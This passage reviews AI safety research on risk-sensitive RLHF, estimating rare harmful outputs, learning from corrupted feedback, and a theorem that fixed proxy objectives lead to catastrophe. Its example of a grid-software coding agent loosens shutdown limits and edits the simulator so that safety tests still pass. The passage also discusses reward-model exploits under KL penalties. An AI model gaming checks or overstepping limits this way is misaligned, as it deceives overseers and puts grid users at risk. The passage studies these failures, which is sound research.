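Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, use stochastic dominance instead of a single tail. They want the trained model to be no more likely than the original to exceed any level of harm. If Q(u) is the harm score at percentile u, their constraint is

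∫ w(u) · (Q_original(u) − Q_trained(u))₊ du ≥ 10,

where w sets the weight of each percentile. Putting all the weight on the highest percentiles makes it a constraint related to CVaR.

The formula counts reductions in harm and ignores increases. With equal weights, a model that lowers the harm score by 11 points in 99% of answers and raises it by 500 in the worst 1% would pass, with a total of 10.9. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the weighted risk is certain to fall by the required amount if harm does not increase at any percentile. They write that such increases typically approach zero as training converges. So the constraint enforces dominance only if training happens to remove the increases.

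The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, using two judges learned from people's comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for harm. The main baseline was Safe RLHF, an earlier method that limits expected harm. The table shows the share of answers that the harm judge used in training rated safe. It also shows the results of a separate test on HarmBench, a collection of adversarial prompts, in which GPT-4o-mini picked the less harmful of two answers.

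| Weighting of percentiles | Safe answers, by the training judge | Wins, ties and losses against Safe RLHF, by the separate judge |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF (baseline) | 93% | – |
| Equal weights | 92% | 38%, 22%, 40% |
| CVaR | 97% | 29%, 47%, 25% |
| Weight rising as a power of the percentile | 96% | 30%, 49%, 21% |
| VaR | 88% | 40%, 29%, 32% |

The CVaR version cut unsafe answers from 7% to 3% according to the judge used in training. According to a separate judge, it won only four percentage points more often than it lost, and its win and loss rates each varied by about seven points across three training runs. It lost to Safe RLHF on helpfulness more often than it won. The power weighting has clearer support because its results varied less than the CVaR version's.

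Both methods fix the degree of caution during training. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead train one model that takes q as an input, so a hospital and a fiction writer could use the same model with different settings. A second network predicts the threshold c in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula for each prompt and each q. They trained the model at five values of q from 10% to 90% and tested it at values in between.

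In the main experiments, which used a 70-million-parameter model, the single model's worst 20% of answers had an average safety score of 8.54. A model trained only for q = 20% scored 8.58, and one trained for q = 90% scored 5.57. A separate language model judged the same answers and chose the specially trained model's in 56% of comparisons, so the single model's flexibility came with a small loss of safety. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that learned judges are imperfect proxies for people and that there is no accepted rule for choosing q. They also recommend restricting users to a validated range of q, since anyone who can set it can make the model less cautious.

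A 10% tail includes far more than the rare disasters that worry an overseer. With q = 0.1%, a batch needs 1,000 answers to contain one from the tail, and the other 999 contribute nothing to the update.

### Looking for rare bad outputs

Training on the worst answers becomes less effective as the model improves, because the model stops producing the answers it should learn to avoid. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) train a second model to produce answers that the reward model scores badly but the main model could still plausibly give. The main model then learns to make those answers less likely, alongside its usual training for reward.

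In a small test, a model completed "This man is a" with at most two tokens (words or parts of words), so the researchers could calculate the exact total probability of an offensive completion. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, that probability fell quickly and then levelled off. With the second model, it kept falling, and average reward was nearly the same.

They also tested language models with 135 million and about a billion parameters on 20,000 ordinary and adversarial prompts. The method achieved a better trade-off between average reward and bad outputs than the baselines, even though its main model received half as many updates to offset the extra computing. This result depended on training close to convergence. With a weaker penalty for departing from the original model, baselines that trained for twice as long did better. For the larger model, each estimate of the rate of bad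 outputs came from 10,000 answers, so even finding no bad outputs would only have shown that the rate was below about 0.03%.

A similar idea makes rare outputs easier to measure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that alters a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, which gives harmful answers more often. The method then weights each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the unsafe version. With 500 samples, it can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 for a given prompt. An overseer who drew 500 answers from the original model would have only a 5% chance of seeing any harmful answers at that rate.

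Both methods save samples but still depend on the judge. Zhao and colleagues count an output as bad if its reward-model score is below a cut-off, so their second model isn't steered toward harmful answers that score above it. False alarms also inflate the measured rate of harm. If the true rate of harmful answers is 0.01% and a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, the measured rate will be about 11 times the true rate, however many samples the overseer draws.

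### Corrupted comparisons

CVaR also makes a learner more sensitive to mistakes in the judge's scores. It gives each outcome in the tail a weight of up to 1/q and all other outcomes a weight of zero. If a judge underestimates harm by 0.5 units in exactly the worst 1% of cases, the estimated average is wrong by 0.005, but the CVaR at q = 1% is wrong by 0.5, 100 times as much.

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, analyse this for a learner that never sees a numerical reward. In each of K episodes, a person compares what the learner did with one fixed reference. An adversary can see the person's answer and reverse it, up to C times in total. The true reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and κ measures how strongly a difference in reward affects which option people prefer. If the learner knows how its actions change the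 world, its CVaR regret is at most of order

(d/κ) · √(K/q) + (d/κ) · C/q,

up to logarithms. The first term is the cost of learning from honest but noisy answers, and the second is the cost of the reversed ones.

With 10,000 episodes and ten reversed answers, and leaving out d/κ, the terms are 100 and 10 for the ordinary average (q = 1), and both are 1,000 for the worst 1% (q = 1%). The ten reversed answers therefore add a tenth to the bound for the average and double the bound for the worst 1%. If the adversary can reverse a fixed share ε of all answers, C is εK, and the bound on average regret doesn't fall below order ε/q however long the learner trains. The same ratio limited the tail bound for a judge with error rate ε.

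Ni and Lai address this by giving less weight to comparisons the learner has little information about. Before each answer arrives, the learner calculates its remaining uncertainty, u, about that kind of comparison. If u exceeds a limit χ, it weights the answer by χ/u instead of 1. No single reversed answer can then shift the estimate by more than a fixed amount, and the learner widens its margin of error enough to cover C such answers.

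They tested this on a small simulated problem with 6,000 episodes, q = 20% and 20 reversed answers. Across four kinds of attack, the method's average total regret was between 2,603 and 2,700. A learner that weighted all comparisons equally and used a wider margin to allow for reversed answers had average total regret between 5,367 and 5,505. A third learner, which assumed honest answers, sometimes had lower regret than both, but only by being overconfident. With 80 reversed answers, the true reward fell outside the third learner's margin of error at some point in every trial.

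The remedy requires the learner to know an upper limit on C, which is easier for vandalism than for honest misunderstanding. If people consistently fail to recognise a kind of harm, they may misjudge every comparison that involves it. C then grows with the length of training and the bound becomes useless.

### Optimising a fixed objective

The results on reversed answers assume that the learner can eventually work out what people want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an agent whose objective stays wrong. Before the agent learns about its environment, designers give it a fixed score for outcomes, called a proxy. The agent then finds the policy with the highest expected proxy score. Marklund and colleagues call such an objective consequentialist because it evaluates only outcomes. Their theorem does not cover objectives that evaluate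 the actions themselves, such as imitating a person.

They define catastrophe by comparison with two kinds of agent. An agent with an arbitrary policy, such as a robot with an untrained neural network, falls over and does little harm. A very capable agent with an arbitrary objective may rearrange the world into something nobody wants. Performance is catastrophic if its expected true reward falls below a level v, chosen to lie between the expected true rewards of these two agents. This definition includes severe failures whether or not people could repair them.

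The theorem gives a minimum amount of information about people's preferences that the proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe:

bits ≥ (1/a) · [v log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b))].

Here b is the average true reward from optimising an arbitrary objective, plus half its standard deviation. And a is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, where attainability is the chance that an agent trying to bring about an outcome could do so, averaged over possible environments.

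If v is 0.5 and b is 0.001, the bracket is about 4 bits. If a is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least four billion bits. A comparison between two options gives at most one bit, so the proxy needs at least four billion comparisons. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be much larger, because an outcome is a complete record of what the agent will observe, and specifying even one safe outcome might take terabytes.

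To see where the factor 1/a comes from, suppose the possible outcomes fall into a billion groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable, and the designers don't know which. The agent will choose the outcome with the highest proxy score in that group. So for the proxy to be safe before the designers know which group is attainable, it must rank a good outcome first in nearly every group.

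Their example is a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its proxy score depends on the number of power cuts and on whether the software passes simulated safety tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The score improves while the risk of a serious blackout rises. Designers could correct this proxy once they noticed the trick, but the theorem concerns how many tricks they would have to rule out beforehand.

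The conditions are strong. The agent must know its environment and optimise perfectly. What people value must be independent of which outcomes are attainable, and knowing the value of one outcome must not help predict the value of any other. The last condition is clearly false for human preferences, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike a similar one.

A second theorem therefore covers a proxy that generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. The bound has the same form, but *a* is now the chance of reaching the most attainable group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this chance may be no higher than for a single outcome, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. But if a group were as broad as "the grid keeps running as it does today", a capable agent could nearly always reach it, and the bound would fall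 to a few bits. How far the theorem applies to real systems therefore depends mainly on whether people's preferences divide the future into a few broad groups or very many narrow ones.

Limiting the agent's optimisation can avoid the problem. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a proxy with very little information can improve on an arbitrary policy if the agent stays close enough to that policy. The proof assumes that some equally reasonable starting policies are better than others, and it doesn't establish how close the agent must stay.

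### Whether weighting the tail helps

The theorem still applies when CVaR replaces the average proxy score. In the simplest case, each policy leads to one certain outcome, so its average score equals its CVaR and the agent makes the same choice under either measure. The grid agent's edited simulator gives good results in the worst 1% of tests as well as on average. CVaR protects against chance outcomes that the proxy gives low scores, but here the proxy's scores are wrong.

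The argument also holds in stochastic environments. The proof assumes only that the agent chooses among the outcome distributions it can bring about, and that everything it knows about people's preferences comes from the proxy. Both assumptions still hold if the agent maximises the CVaR of the proxy. With the same information, no rule for choosing among those distributions can achieve a higher expected true reward than maximising expected true reward directly, so a CVaR rule needs at least as many bits. Judging success by the tail of the true reward would only make the requirement harder to meet, because the average of the worst cases can't exceed the overall average.

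Tail weighting does help with a narrower problem, which is heavy-tailed errors in the reward. RLHF usually includes a penalty based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original ones. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that this penalty doesn't prevent failure when the errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose one in a million of the original model's outputs has a mistaken score of a million. A model trained to produce such outputs 0.1% of the time raises its average score by about 1,000, with a KL divergence of only 0.006.

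Those outputs would raise the average of the lowest-scoring 10% only if they made up more than 90% of everything the model produces, which takes a KL divergence of at least 12. Strictly limiting the divergence to, say, 1 would therefore block this exploit under CVaR but not under the ordinary average. A penalty on divergence wouldn't block it, because producing only such outputs requires a divergence of about 14, and a penalty weight of 1 would subtract just 14 points from a score of a million.

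A system can escape the theorem only if it can choose without depending on scores given to outcomes in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the objective while the agent works, with people giving feedback on what it does and answering its questions about uncertain cases. People would then have to judge only the situations that arise, but some harm could occur before they correct the agent. A system can also fall back on a trusted action, as learners with a mentor do. Calibrated Collective Oversight also has such a fallback, but it still needs correct observations of losses to determine when to use it.
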